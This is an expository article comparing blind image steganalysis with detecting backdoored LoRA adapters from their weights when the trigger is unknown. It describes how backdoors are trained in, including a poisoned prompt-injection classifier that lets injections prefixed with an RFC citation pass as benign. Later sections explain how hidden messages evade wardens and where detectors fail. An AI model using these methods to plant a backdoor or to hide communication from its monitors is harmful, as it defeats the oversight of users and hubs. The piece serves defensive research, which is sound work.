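# Blind steganalysis and the detection of backdoored model weights when the trigger is unknown

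## Hidden messages, backdoors and LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is a small file of trained numbers that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own weights. People share adapters through public hubs, especially Hugging Face, and anyone can upload one. An uploader can train an adapter to contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, that the uploader keeps secret. Someone who downloads the adapter has to decide whether it is safe from only the file and any description the uploader provided.

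Blind steganalysis, also called universal steganalysis, is an older approach to a similar problem. It detects hidden messages in files, usually photographs, without knowledge of the message or the method that hid it. It compares statistics of a suspect file with those of ordinary files and flags files that deviate. Some recent backdoor detectors also compute statistics, in their case from an adapter's weights, without running the model or guessing the trigger. How well the comparison holds depends mostly on whether adapters without a backdoor are alike enough for a backdoor to stand out. It is not obvious that they are, or that ordinary photographs were ever alike enough for hidden messages to stand out.

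Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models in 2025, about half with fewer than 200 downloads. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of community LoRA adapters, and that users often deploy them after at most a quick sanity check. So a typical file has few earlier users who might have noticed something odd.

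Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a Windows trojan to the end of the model file and later altered the chat template (the text that wraps every prompt) so that the model would print the command to unpack it. A scanner can detect bytes that don't belong in a model file, but a trained backdoor adds none because it is stored in ordinary, correctly formatted weights. Düzgün's count is therefore not an estimate of how many trained backdoors are on Hugging Face. Security companies have started to treat trained backdoors as a threat too. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss poisoned datasets and model checkpoints that lead to remote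 code execution, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography hides the existence of a message, while cryptography hides only its meaning. This matters when communicating in secret is itself incriminating. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of a soldier who exchanges encrypted messages with a hostile government, which would be suspicious even if nobody deciphered them.

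The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard version of the hidden-message problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, Willy. If Willy sees an encrypted letter, or anything else suspicious, he puts them both in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent. Simmons applied the problem to arms control. According to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might send the forbidden information without being detected by its monitoring.

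*Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) sets out the digital version formally. The sender starts with a cover, such as a photograph. An embedding method takes the cover, the payload (here, the secret message) and a key shared by the sender and recipient, and produces a stego object, which should look like any other photograph. The recipient uses the key to extract the payload and does not need the original cover. The warden sees only the objects being sent and must classify each one as cover or stego.

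The simplest embedding method overwrites the last bit of each pixel. In a greyscale image with eight bits per pixel, brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a pixel of 142 either stays at 142 or becomes 143, a change nobody can see. This method hides one bit per pixel, which is an eighth of the uncompressed image data, or about 125 kilobytes in an image of a million pixels.

A steganalyst tries to find out which photographs in a collection, if any, contain a hidden message, whereas a codebreaker already knows he has a message and tries to read it. By Böhme's definition, a steganalyst has broken a steganographic system once he can tell covers from stego objects better than by guessing. He doesn't need to read the hidden message, and usually couldn't, because a careful sender encrypts it before embedding it.

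Böhme and Anderson both assume that the warden, Willy, knows the embedding method and lacks only the key. In blind steganalysis he doesn't know the method either, and has only his knowledge of what covers look like. Anderson shows how much depends on this knowledge with a thought experiment about compression. Suppose someone could compress covers perfectly, so that every string of bits decompressed into a plausible cover. Alice could then decompress her encrypted message into an innocent-looking cover, and Willy would have to let it pass. He can detect hidden messages only because nobody has such a compressor. In practice Alice and Willy each have an imperfect model of the cover source, and Alice risks detection if Willy's is better.

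Willy, the warden, may also interfere with messages. Postal censors in the Second World War shifted the hands of watches in the mail and rephrased telegrams to destroy any hidden messages they had not found. Anderson calls a warden who interferes active and one who only watches passive. Steganalysis and inspecting an adapter for a backdoor are both tasks for a passive warden.

### A behaviour that testing does not find

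*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a backdoored model that prints "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". (A token is a piece of text that a model processes as one unit.) Ordinary prompts rarely contain "cf", and without it the model answers normally. To install the backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, then trains the model as usual.

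Researchers demonstrated backdoor attacks on image classifiers in 2017. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended them to published language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They poisoned the weights so that a backdoor appeared after someone else fine-tuned the model for a task of their own, with success rates as high as 100%.

Lelle's experiments show that a backdoor can barely change an adapter's accuracy on ordinary prompts, the one figure a user is likely to check. The adapter was meant to distinguish harmless prompts from prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. To poison it, Lelle took 546 labelled training examples and added a small number of injections that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". An adapter trained without these additions classified 95.7% of the 116 test prompts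 correctly. When the phrase was put in front of injections, it labelled 1.7% of them benign, a figure known as the attack success rate. With 25 poisoned examples, accuracy on ordinary prompts was again 95.7%, but the attack success rate was 100%. Across thirty more adapters, trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate rose from about 31% to 94%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%.

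Testing fails here because a test set measures behaviour only on the inputs in it. A suspicious user could try out triggers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, which is too many to test. Guesses close to the trigger help only sometimes. Lelle's adapter responded to almost any citation of an RFC (one of a series of internet standards documents), with 96% attack success on average, but citations of the same shape to ISO, OWASP or CWE documents worked only 17% of the time. A tester who correctly guessed that the trigger was a reference to some technical standard, and then tried ISO numbers, could easily have missed it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, had the same problem when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. An intervention they built from the trigger worked better than one they built from general questions, but a real user would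 not have the trigger.

Lelle's defender has the adapter's weights, the base model's weights and the claimed task, and can run the adapter on any input, but has neither the training data nor the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the defender also cannot run the adapter. They argue that a hub screening thousands of adapters cannot feasibly probe each one and would not know what to probe for.

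### What is in the file

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, each of which multiplies an input vector x. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead keep the original matrix W₀ frozen and train an addition to it, the update ΔW, so that the layer computes W₀x + ΔWx. They force the update to be a product of two thin matrices:

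ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the trainer picks and keeps small. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product is then zero and the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model. (A constant factor α/r also scales the update.)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

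Files of that size are easy to share. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists risks of sharing them, including the rapid spread of malicious adapters and the difficulty of seeing hidden behaviour in the weights. This difficulty is partly algebraic, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product, and therefore ΔW, unchanged. The two thin matrices are thus partly arbitrary, and it makes more sense to examine ΔW.

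The defender has one advantage over Willy, who never sees the photograph as it was before embedding. The base model is public, and the adapter file gives the exact change to it. But that change mixes everything the adapter learned, including the legitimate task and any backdoor. Ideally, the defender would also have the adapter that the same person would have trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. That adapter would serve as the cover, but in most cases it never existed.

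### Measuring a matrix, scoring a detector

A weight statistic is a number computed from the weights alone. A small example is enough to illustrate two of the most common. Suppose the rank is 1, B is the column (1, 0) and A is the row (3, 4). The product ΔW = BA then has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0).

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix: square all the entries, add them up, take the square root. Here it is √(9 + 16) = 5. Singular values describe how that size is spread over directions. Apply a two-by-two matrix to all vectors of length 1, which form a circle, and the results form an ellipse; the singular values are the half-lengths of its two axes. For this ΔW they are 5 and 0, because the ellipse has collapsed into a line. Now take the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3). Its Frobenius norm is also 5, but its singular values are 4 and 3. The two updates are equally large, and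 only the first puts everything into a single direction. (An update of rank r has at most r singular values above zero.)

The largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values is 1 for the first matrix and 4/7, about 0.57, for the second. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues include this ratio among their statistics because they expect a simple rule such as "cf" → "HACKED" to dominate an update and concentrate it in the largest singular value.

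A detector turns such statistics into a score, and a high score means the adapter is probably poisoned. Suppose four benign adapters score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three poisoned ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the user rejects everything above 0.45, they reject all three poisoned adapters and one of the four benign ones. The false positive rate, the share of benign items flagged, is then 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers this rate to zero but misses one of the three poisoned adapters.

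The AUC summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores above a random benign one. In the example, the poisoned adapter scores higher in eleven of the twelve such pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. Steganalysis researchers sometimes rescale the AUC so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. Böhme lists this version as "detector reliability", and the example's detector scores about 0.83 on it.

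For a hub, the false positive rate matters more than the AUC. If backdoored models were as rare as the malicious files in Düzgün's scan, five in 3.27 million, a detector that caught all five with a 1% false positive rate would also raise about 32,700 false alarms.

### The argument from steganalysis to adapters

The case for looking for unknown backdoors in weights, put as an analogy with steganalysis, rests on four premises:

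1. A warden can detect hidden messages without knowing what they are or how the sender embedded them.
2. He can do so because embedding disturbs regularities that covers have.
3. Installing a backdoor disturbs an adapter's weights in a comparable way.
4. The weights of benign adapters have regularities stable enough for the disturbance to show.

If all four hold, a defender with a large enough reference set of benign adapters can flag a poisoned adapter without knowing its trigger.

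Overwriting the last bits of an image's pixels can leave traces that steganalysis can detect. A pixel's last bit looks like noise, but it has some correlation with the pixel's higher bits and with neighbouring pixels, while encrypted payload bits have none. The more pixels Alice overwrites, the weaker this correlation gets, whatever her message is. Feature-based detectors test for many such traces at once.

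The inference from images to weights is weaker. Alice alters a finished photograph, whereas an attacker who poisons an adapter trains it in one go on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples and overwrites nothing. The two cases are "comparable" only if training on the mixture leaves the weights measurably different from what clean training would have left, which has to be tested by experiment. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report such a difference, but the attackers they tested were not trying to avoid their detector.

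Even a real difference can be too small to detect. If a backdoor raises some weight statistic by 1 but changing only the random seed moves it by 10, a detector based on that statistic would be useless, even though training on the mixture had disturbed the weights. Similarly, Lelle found that a statistic that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a model of 1.5 billion parameters had an AUC of only 0.65 on one of 7 billion, where the seed accounted for more of the variation than the number of poisoned examples did. Task, rank, base model and training settings may also affect the weights. Such differences between benign adapters, which have nothing to do with backdoors, are called nuisance variation, and the argument holds only if they are small or predictable. Photographs also vary with the camera, settings and processing software, so the regularities a warden learned from one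 camera may not hold for the next.

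## How blind steganalysis works

### What the steganalyst does not know

*A review on blind detection for image steganography* (2008) calls steganalysis blind only when the steganalyst does not know the embedding method. Not knowing the message does not affect detection, since even the most specialised detector measures only what embedding did to the file. The key matters more, because in many embedding methods it determines which pixels carry the message. Without it, the steganalyst has to take statistics over the whole image, including pixels that carry none of the message.

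Finding the key is a separate, later step. *Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný, 2014), a report on joint work with Andrew Ker, describes one way to do it. Each candidate key implies a message length, and a statistical estimate of the true length makes most candidates implausible. With OutGuess, a program that hides messages in JPEG photographs, about six images that shared a key were enough to identify the key. But the attacker had to know which program was used and already be sure that the images held messages.

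Inspecting an adapter is not blind in this sense just because the trigger is unknown. A defender who knows how attackers usually poison adapters can poison a few hundred with triggers of their own choosing and train a detector on them. That defender is like a steganalyst who knows the embedding method but not the message.

### A test for one embedding method

The first detectors each targeted a single known method, and the simplest detects overwritten last bits. Overwriting the last bit can turn a pixel value of 142 into 143, or 143 into 142, but never 142 into 141. Pixel values therefore form closed pairs, such as 140 and 141 or 142 and 143. Encrypted payload bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so a pixel that carries one is equally likely to end up at either value in its pair. The more pixels Alice uses, the closer the counts of the two values in each pair become. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000)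 based a statistical test on this effect in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*.

Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, gives the expected counts. If c(140) and c(141) are the cover's counts and q is the share of pixels that carry payload, the expected number of pixels at 140 after embedding is

(1 − q/2) · c(140) + (q/2) · c(141)

Here is an invented histogram for 480 pixels:

| Pixel value | Cover | Expected at q = 0.5 | Expected at q = 1 |
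|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 141 | 90 | 105 | 120 |
| 142 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 143 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 144 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 145 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Chi-square | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from perfectly even pairs. Each value contributes the squared difference between its actual count and half the pair's total, divided by half the total. For 140 in the cover, this is (150 − 120)²/120 = 7.5, and the six values together give 30. If the pairs were really even, chance would produce a result that large about once in 700,000 tries, so these 480 pixels almost certainly aren't fully embedded. A fully embedded image would have counts scattered around the last column, such as 124, 116, 77, 83, 41 and 39, which give a chi-square of 0.54.

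A small value is therefore suspicious. The steganalyst can compute it without the cover, because embedding moves pixels within a pair and leaves the pair's total unchanged.

The test can miss short messages. At q = 0.5 the differences within pairs are still half as large as in the cover, and in an image with a thousand times as many pixels the expected chi-square would be about 7,500 instead of 7.5. If Alice scatters a message over half the pixels, the pairs stay clearly uneven and the image passes. But if she fills the pixels in order from the top, the steganalyst can detect the message by testing the top of the image separately.

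Alice can also change the embedding method. In LSB matching, a pixel whose last bit needs to change goes up or down by 1 at random, so 142 may become 141 or 143. Values no longer stay within closed pairs, so the test that relies on those pairs fails. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* (2004) describes the field as alternating between better embedding methods and successful attacks, and presents an attack on an algorithm Franz designed to withstand histogram tests. A steganalyst who writes one test per method can respond only after each new method appears, which is the practical reason for wanting a blind detector.

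### From pixels to features

Researchers build most blind detectors by suppressing the image's content, computing features from what remains, and training a classifier on those features.

Content is a problem because it is much larger than the embedding noise. Brightness can vary by a hundred or more across a photograph, while embedding changes a pixel by 1. A high-pass filter removes most of the content by comparing each pixel with its surroundings. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) gives an example of a filter that covers a square of five by five pixels. It multiplies the central pixel by −12, the four pixels next to it by 8, the four diagonal ones by −6 and the outer ones by smaller numbers, then adds the results and divides by 12. The multipliers sum to zero, so a uniform area gives 0 whether dark or bright. An area where brightness rises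 steadily also gives 0. If embedding raises the central pixel by 1 in either area, the result is −1.

Differences between neighbouring pixels are an even simpler filter. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, used them to detect methods such as LSB matching. For example, a row of pixels with values 140, 142, 143, 143, 145 has differences 2, 1, 0, 2. If embedding raises the third pixel to 144, the differences become 2, 2, −1, 2. Changing one pixel alters two differences, and therefore the transitions from one difference to the next. The features are the frequencies of these transitions, such as how often a 1 comes after a 2, or after a 2 and a 0.

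In the earlier *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines*, Lyu and Farid used wavelets to split an image into bands that each hold detail of one orientation at one scale. For every band they computed the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Descriptions of their method call the last two "higher-order" statistics. They then predicted the size of each value from nine related ones: its neighbours in the same band, and values at the coarser scale, in another orientation and in the other two colours. An edge in a photograph tends to appear in all of these places, but there is no reason to expect embedding noise to do so. They computed the same four statistics for the prediction errors, which gave eight numbers per band. Three orientations, three scales and three colours make 27 bands, so there were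 216 features in total.

Later researchers computed far more features. If differences can range from −3 to 3, there are 49 possible pairs of successive differences, 343 triples and 2,401 runs of four. Rich models combine tallies of this kind from many filters. Pevný compares a rich set of 7,850 features with an older set of 274 and reports that rich features can detect smaller payloads when the steganalyst trains on labelled examples. They are also slow to compute. One rich set took about 25 minutes per megapixel until Pevný and Ker rewrote the code for graphics cards and cut the time to 2.6 seconds.

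Neural networks merge the last two steps by training the features and the classifier together. According to Chaumont, a convolutional network first came close to rich models in 2015, and by 2018 several had overtaken them. Unlike ordinary image classifiers, most of these networks begin with fixed high-pass filters (Yedroudj-Net, from 2018, has 30), and most average neighbouring values instead of keeping only the largest. Both choices protect the weak embedding signal. With fixed filters, 4,000 pairs of cover and stego objects could be enough for training, while SRNet, which learns all its filters, needed more than 15,000.

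Whether a detector is blind depends on what the steganalyst trained it on. A network trained on pairs from one embedding method is still a detector for that method, however general its architecture, and so is a rich-feature classifier trained on such pairs. The many features only let the steganalyst use the same design against many methods.

### Estimating the cover from the suspect file

*Calibration Techniques* points out that most features vary a lot among covers, sometimes by more than embedding changes them. Suppose a feature ranges from 2 to 9 in ordinary photographs and embedding raises it by 1. A value of 6 is then very weak evidence of embedding. But it would be strong evidence if the steganalyst knew that this photograph's value was 5 before any embedding. Calibration is an attempt to estimate that original value from the suspect file.

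The best-known version, which Fridrich and colleagues introduced in 2002, is for JPEG images. A JPEG file divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores each block as 64 coefficients, which JPEG embedding methods alter. The steganalyst decompresses the suspect image, cuts off four rows and four columns, and compresses it again with the same settings. The picture looks the same, but the new blocks straddle the boundaries of the old ones, so most traces of the embedding disappear. The features of this second image are therefore an estimate of the cover's features, and the classifier uses the difference between the two images' features. In 2005, Ker proposed shrinking the suspect image instead when it is uncompressed, which averages out much of the noise that embedding added.

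*Feature-Based Steganalysis for JPEG Images* combined calibration with a blind classifier, after a single calibrated feature, the visibility of block edges, had proved enough to detect an embedding scheme easily. Calibration needs no knowledge of the message or the key, but it does need a way to disturb the file that destroys the traces of embedding and keeps everything else. JPEG's rigid grid provides one. A defender with a suspect adapter would also like an estimate of its missing benign counterpart, but an adapter has no such grid.

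Suspect files can also serve as their own training set, without anyone labeling them. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2016), in *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets*, start with a mixed collection A, in which each image contains either one hidden message or none. They embed a message in every image in A to get collection B, then another in every image in B to get collection C. Images in A have zero or one embedding, those in B one or two, and those in C two or three. A classifier trained to distinguish A from C should therefore group the images in B that have one embedding, which were covers in A, with A, and those that have two, which were stego objects in A, with C.

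This works only if the steganalyst embeds with the same method as Alice and at roughly the same rate, and Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume the steganalyst knows both. Their method is unsupervised, because it needs no labelled examples, but it is not blind. The two terms are easy to confuse because a detector trained only on covers is often called both.

### Training on several methods or on covers alone

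One way to detect unknown embedding methods is to train a detector on a few known ones and hope that it generalizes. The alternative, one-class detection, is to train on covers alone and flag whatever looks unlike them. One-class detection is closer to the argument about adapters, where a reference set of benign adapters is supposed to be enough.

Lyu and Farid took 40,000 photographs from one website, trained a one-class detector on 32,000 of them, and used five programs to embed messages of four sizes in others. The detector encloses the training covers in the smallest possible sphere in a transformed feature space, leaving out a few outliers, and classifies any image outside the sphere as stego. A single sphere caught only 11% to 18% of the largest messages. Four smaller spheres, each around one cluster of covers, caught 42% to 66%. Some of the gain came from allowing more false alarms,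 which rose from 0.1% to 1.0% of covers. With more than four spheres, false alarms rose considerably.

They compared this with a two-class detector trained on covers and on stego objects from two of the programs, Jsteg and F5. It flagged 0.9% of covers by mistake, so the comparison is fair. The table gives the share of stego objects that each detector caught, averaged over OutGuess, Jphide and Steghide, the three programs that neither had trained on:

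| Message size | Trained on covers, Jsteg and F5 | Trained on covers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8 KB | 74% | 54% |
| 4.7 KB | 60% | 39% |
| 1.2 KB | 31% | 29% |
| 0.3 KB | 6% | 14% |

The average cover file was 85.7 KB, so the largest message was more than a fifth of its size. For messages that large, training on examples from two embedding programs helped a good deal in detecting three others. The one-class detector did better only for the smallest messages, and it missed six out of seven of those.

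Lyu and Farid nevertheless argue that a one-class detector is more likely to generalise to new programs. Their comparison with a third detector, which they trained only on covers and Jsteg, partly supports this. Against the largest messages, the one-class detector did better on Jphide (58% to 39%) and slightly better on F5, but worse on OutGuess (63% to 76%) and Steghide (42% to 53%). Training on covers and one known program was therefore better than training on covers alone for only some targets, while training on covers and two known programs was better for any message of useful length.

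A 1% false alarm rate is as much of a problem in steganalysis as on a model hub. If one photograph in a thousand held a large message, false alarms would outnumber detections by about 18 to 1.

### Covers from many cameras

Lyu and Farid's training and test covers came from the same collection. *New Blind Steganalysis Framework Combining Image Retrieval and Outlier Detection* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made the task more realistic by using photographs from ten camera models and never taking the suspect image and the reference images from the same physical camera. The loss of accuracy when sources differ is called cover-source mismatch. The paper measured payload in bits per non-zero coefficient (bpnc). At 0.2 bpnc, a JPEG file carries one payload bit for every five non-zero coefficients.

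With 200 reference images picked at random from all ten models, a one-class detector was useless against nsF5, an improved version of F5. Its AUC was 0.50 at 0.6 bpnc, a large payload, and slightly below 0.5 at smaller ones. So Wu and colleagues first searched for the 200 images whose sensor noise most resembled the suspect's, which tended to come from the same camera model. They then computed the suspect's local outlier factor, which compares its distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from theirs. If an image lies 6 units from its neighbours and they lie 2 units from their own, its factor is about 3; an ordinary image has a factor near 1. With both changes the AUCs were:

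| Payload | nsF5 | MB1 | MB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bpnc | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 bpnc | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 bpnc | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 bpnc | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of reference images. With random ones, the outlier factor reached only 0.54, 0.72 and 0.81 at 0.6 bpnc. The search was crude, since only about two thirds of the images it found came from the right camera model. At 0.6 bpnc, the method still beat a classifier trained on the correct embedding method and payload but on images from another source. Wu and colleagues describe results below 0.2 bpnc as almost random guessing. Newer embedding methods, which concentrate their changes where an image is hardest to predict, were nearly safe from detection even at 0.6 bpnc, with an AUC of 0.56 for J-UNIWARD and 0.61 for UED.

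### Many images from one sender

Judging users instead of individual images can give a stronger signal. Pevný and Ker collected public photographs from a social network and used 200 images from each of 4,000 users. In each trial, they took 100 images from every user in a random group, hid a message in one user's images, and ranked the whole group by suspicion. Their method assumes that most users are innocent and needs no training examples. In its simplest form, it computes an average feature vector for each user, measures the distances between these averages, and ranks users by their local outlier factors.

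With the older set of 274 features, the detector reliably picked out the guilty user once the payload exceeded about 0.15 bpnc, even among 1,600 users. This is the best result for a detector that has no examples of embedding. The result depends on having a hundred images per person. The ranking also always puts someone at the top, even when no one is guilty. Pevný names differences between users' cameras and images as the main reason innocent users come under suspicion.

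Pevný and Ker found in 2013 that rich features did worse, contrary to what one would expect. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías describe the problem as a lack of sensitivity and say that rich features need information about embedding methods to be useful in universal detection. Wu and colleagues later had the same problem with single images. When they switched to a rich feature set, their AUC for MB2 at 0.6 bpnc fell from 0.97 to 0.56.

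A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the features are independent and each has a variance of 1 among covers. The squared distance between two covers then averages 2 per feature, with a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8. For 274 features, the total averages 548, with a standard deviation of 47. If embedding shifts twenty of the features by 3 each, it adds 180 to the squared distance, which is almost four standard deviations and easy to notice. With 7,850 features, the total averages 15,700 with a standard deviation of 251, so the same 180 is less than one standard deviation and hard to detect. A classifier trained with labelled stego objects can learn which twenty features matter and ignore the rest, but a detector trained only on covers has no way to identify them.

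Pevný and Ker's remedy, calibrated least squares, uses known embedding methods to find the useful directions in feature space and then hands only those to the outlier detector. (The name is unrelated to shifting the JPEG grid.) It looks for the direction w that maximises

2yᵀXₛw − wᵀX꜀ᵀX꜀w − λ‖w‖²

The rows of Xₛ and X꜀ are the feature vectors of stego objects and covers, and y lists the payload of each stego object. The first term is large if features move along w as the payload grows. The second subtracts the variation of covers along w, and the third keeps w from growing without limit. A direction therefore scores higher if embedding moves features by 1 and covers vary by 0.5 than if embedding moves features by 3 and covers vary by 30.

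Pevný and Ker tested this with five embedding methods, learning the directions from one method and looking for a user of another. The guilty user hid 0.1 bpnc in as few images as possible. Random guessing would put this user at rank 50.5 out of 100 on average. Without information about embedding, rich features gave average ranks between 23 and 40, depending on the method. Directions learned from the right method gave average ranks between 1.1 and 2.1, and directions from a wrong method gave average ranks between 1.1 and 15.5, so even the worst mismatch was better than having no examples. These ranks are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the number of directions that worked best on the test data.

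Examples of a different embedding method did not always help. When the guilty user used F5 and spread the message across all the images in proportion to their capacity, the user's average rank worsened from 9.5 without any examples to 25.9 with directions learned from JPHide&Seek. Examples of one method help detect another when both disturb similar features, but a steganalyst facing an unknown method can't check beforehand whether it does.

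The most successful blind detectors have been blind only to the particular embedding method in use, and were trained on examples of other methods. Detection from covers alone has worked for large payloads and for people who send many images, but has been close to guessing for a small message in a single photograph. Even detection from covers alone relied on knowledge about embedding, because Pevný and Ker required features that respond to embedding and mostly ignore content, and identifying those features required studying stego objects.

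## What a cover distribution is and whether images have one

Every blind detector compares a suspect image with some notion of what covers look like. The cover distribution makes that notion exact by assigning to every possible file the probability that a given source produces it. A warden who knew this distribution and the matching one for stego objects could use the best possible test, but his errors would still have a lower limit. This leaves open whether anyone can know the distribution of photographs.

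### Security as a distance between distributions

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a file. Let P(x) be the probability that the source produces file x as a cover, and Q(x) the probability that x turns up as a stego object. Cachin measures how far apart the two distributions are by their relative entropy:

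D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible files. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A steganographic system is ε-secure if this relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

Suppose a source produces four photographs with equal probability, and stego objects are equally likely to be any of eight photographs, including those four. Each of the four covers contributes ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = ¼ bit, so the relative entropy is 1 bit. A warden who flags only the four photographs that never occur as covers raises no false alarms and misses half of the stego objects.

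No detector can do better than that without false alarms. Processing a file cannot increase the relative entropy, and a verdict of "cover" or "stego" is just a very short summary of the file. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a miss, it follows that

α · log₂( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log₂( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ ε

With no false alarms (α = 0), this reduces to β ≥ 2^−ε, so β is at least one half when ε = 1. When ε is small, allowing some false alarms hardly helps. At ε = 0.01, a warden who accepts false alarms on 5% of covers can catch at most about 8% of stego objects.

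The bound holds for any possible detector. This includes detectors that use the feature sets of blind steganalysis, since computing features from a file can lose evidence but never add any. Steganalysts use features because they cannot work with the distribution of whole files.

Evidence adds up over many images. If Alice sends n independent images, each with relative entropy ε, the probability that the best test misses the hidden content falls roughly as 2^−nε for any fixed rate of false alarms. At ε = 0.01, that probability is about one in a thousand after 1,000 images. Alice can avoid this only by hiding less in each image as she sends more.

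Perfect security is possible in this model. If covers are strings of random bits, Alice can combine her message with an equally long random key, and the result is also a string of random bits. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Security in practice therefore depends on how accurately the model describes real data.

### The square root law

A simple case shows how quickly a message becomes detectable. Suppose a cover consists of n independent values, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and embedding a payload of size m raises every value by m/n.

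Call the shift δ. At a value x, the natural logarithm of the cover density divided by the stego density is δ²/2 − δx. The average of x over covers is 0, which leaves a relative entropy of δ²/2 per value. For independent values the relative entropies add up, so the total is

n · (m/n)² / 2 = m² / 2n

This is in natural units, or nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits, and the bound on misses becomes e^−D.

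| Values in the cover (n) | Payload (m) | Payload per value | Relative entropy (nats) | Lower bound on misses with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A cover a hundred times larger can carry only ten times the payload at the same risk. If Alice instead keeps the payload at 1% of the cover, the relative entropy rises a hundredfold and she loses nearly all protection. This is because embedding moves the sum of all the values by m, while chance moves it by about √n, so Alice is safe only while m stays small compared with √n.

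Real embedding methods change some pixels by 1 and leave the rest alone, rather than raising every pixel by the same tiny amount. If embedding changes a small share q of the values, the relative entropy per value is still roughly proportional to q². With q = m/n, the total is again proportional to m²/n.

Andrew Ker proved a result of this kind in 2007 for a message spread over a batch of images. In 2009 Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved it for single covers in which each value depends on the one before it. According to this square root law, as n grows, the warden makes almost no errors if the payload grows faster than √n, and is left guessing if it grows more slowly. The proofs assume that the warden knows the cover distribution, that Alice's embedding method preserves it imperfectly, and that she makes her changes independently. If Alice knew the distribution exactly, she could avoid this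 limit by preserving it. The law limits the number of changes rather than the number of bits, since a good code can convey somewhat more than one bit per change.

Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested the square root law in 2008 with real embedding methods and detectors, on pixels and JPEG coefficients. They used sets of covers that differed in size but were otherwise as alike as possible, and found that the payload at a given level of detectability grew roughly with the square root of the cover's size. This is good evidence that photographs from a controlled source behave enough like the model for the law to be useful. It also qualifies Böhme's estimate that even the best-known methods cannot securely embed more than 1% of the cover's size, because a percentage that is safe for a small image is too high for a large one.

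### Natural covers are known only from samples

Photographs, unlike the output of a random number generator, don't come from a distribution that someone specified, so what anyone knows about natural covers comes from the covers they have observed. *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (Böhme, 2009) argues that the prisoners' problem therefore has an empirical side, which theorists can define away only by greatly simplifying the problem.

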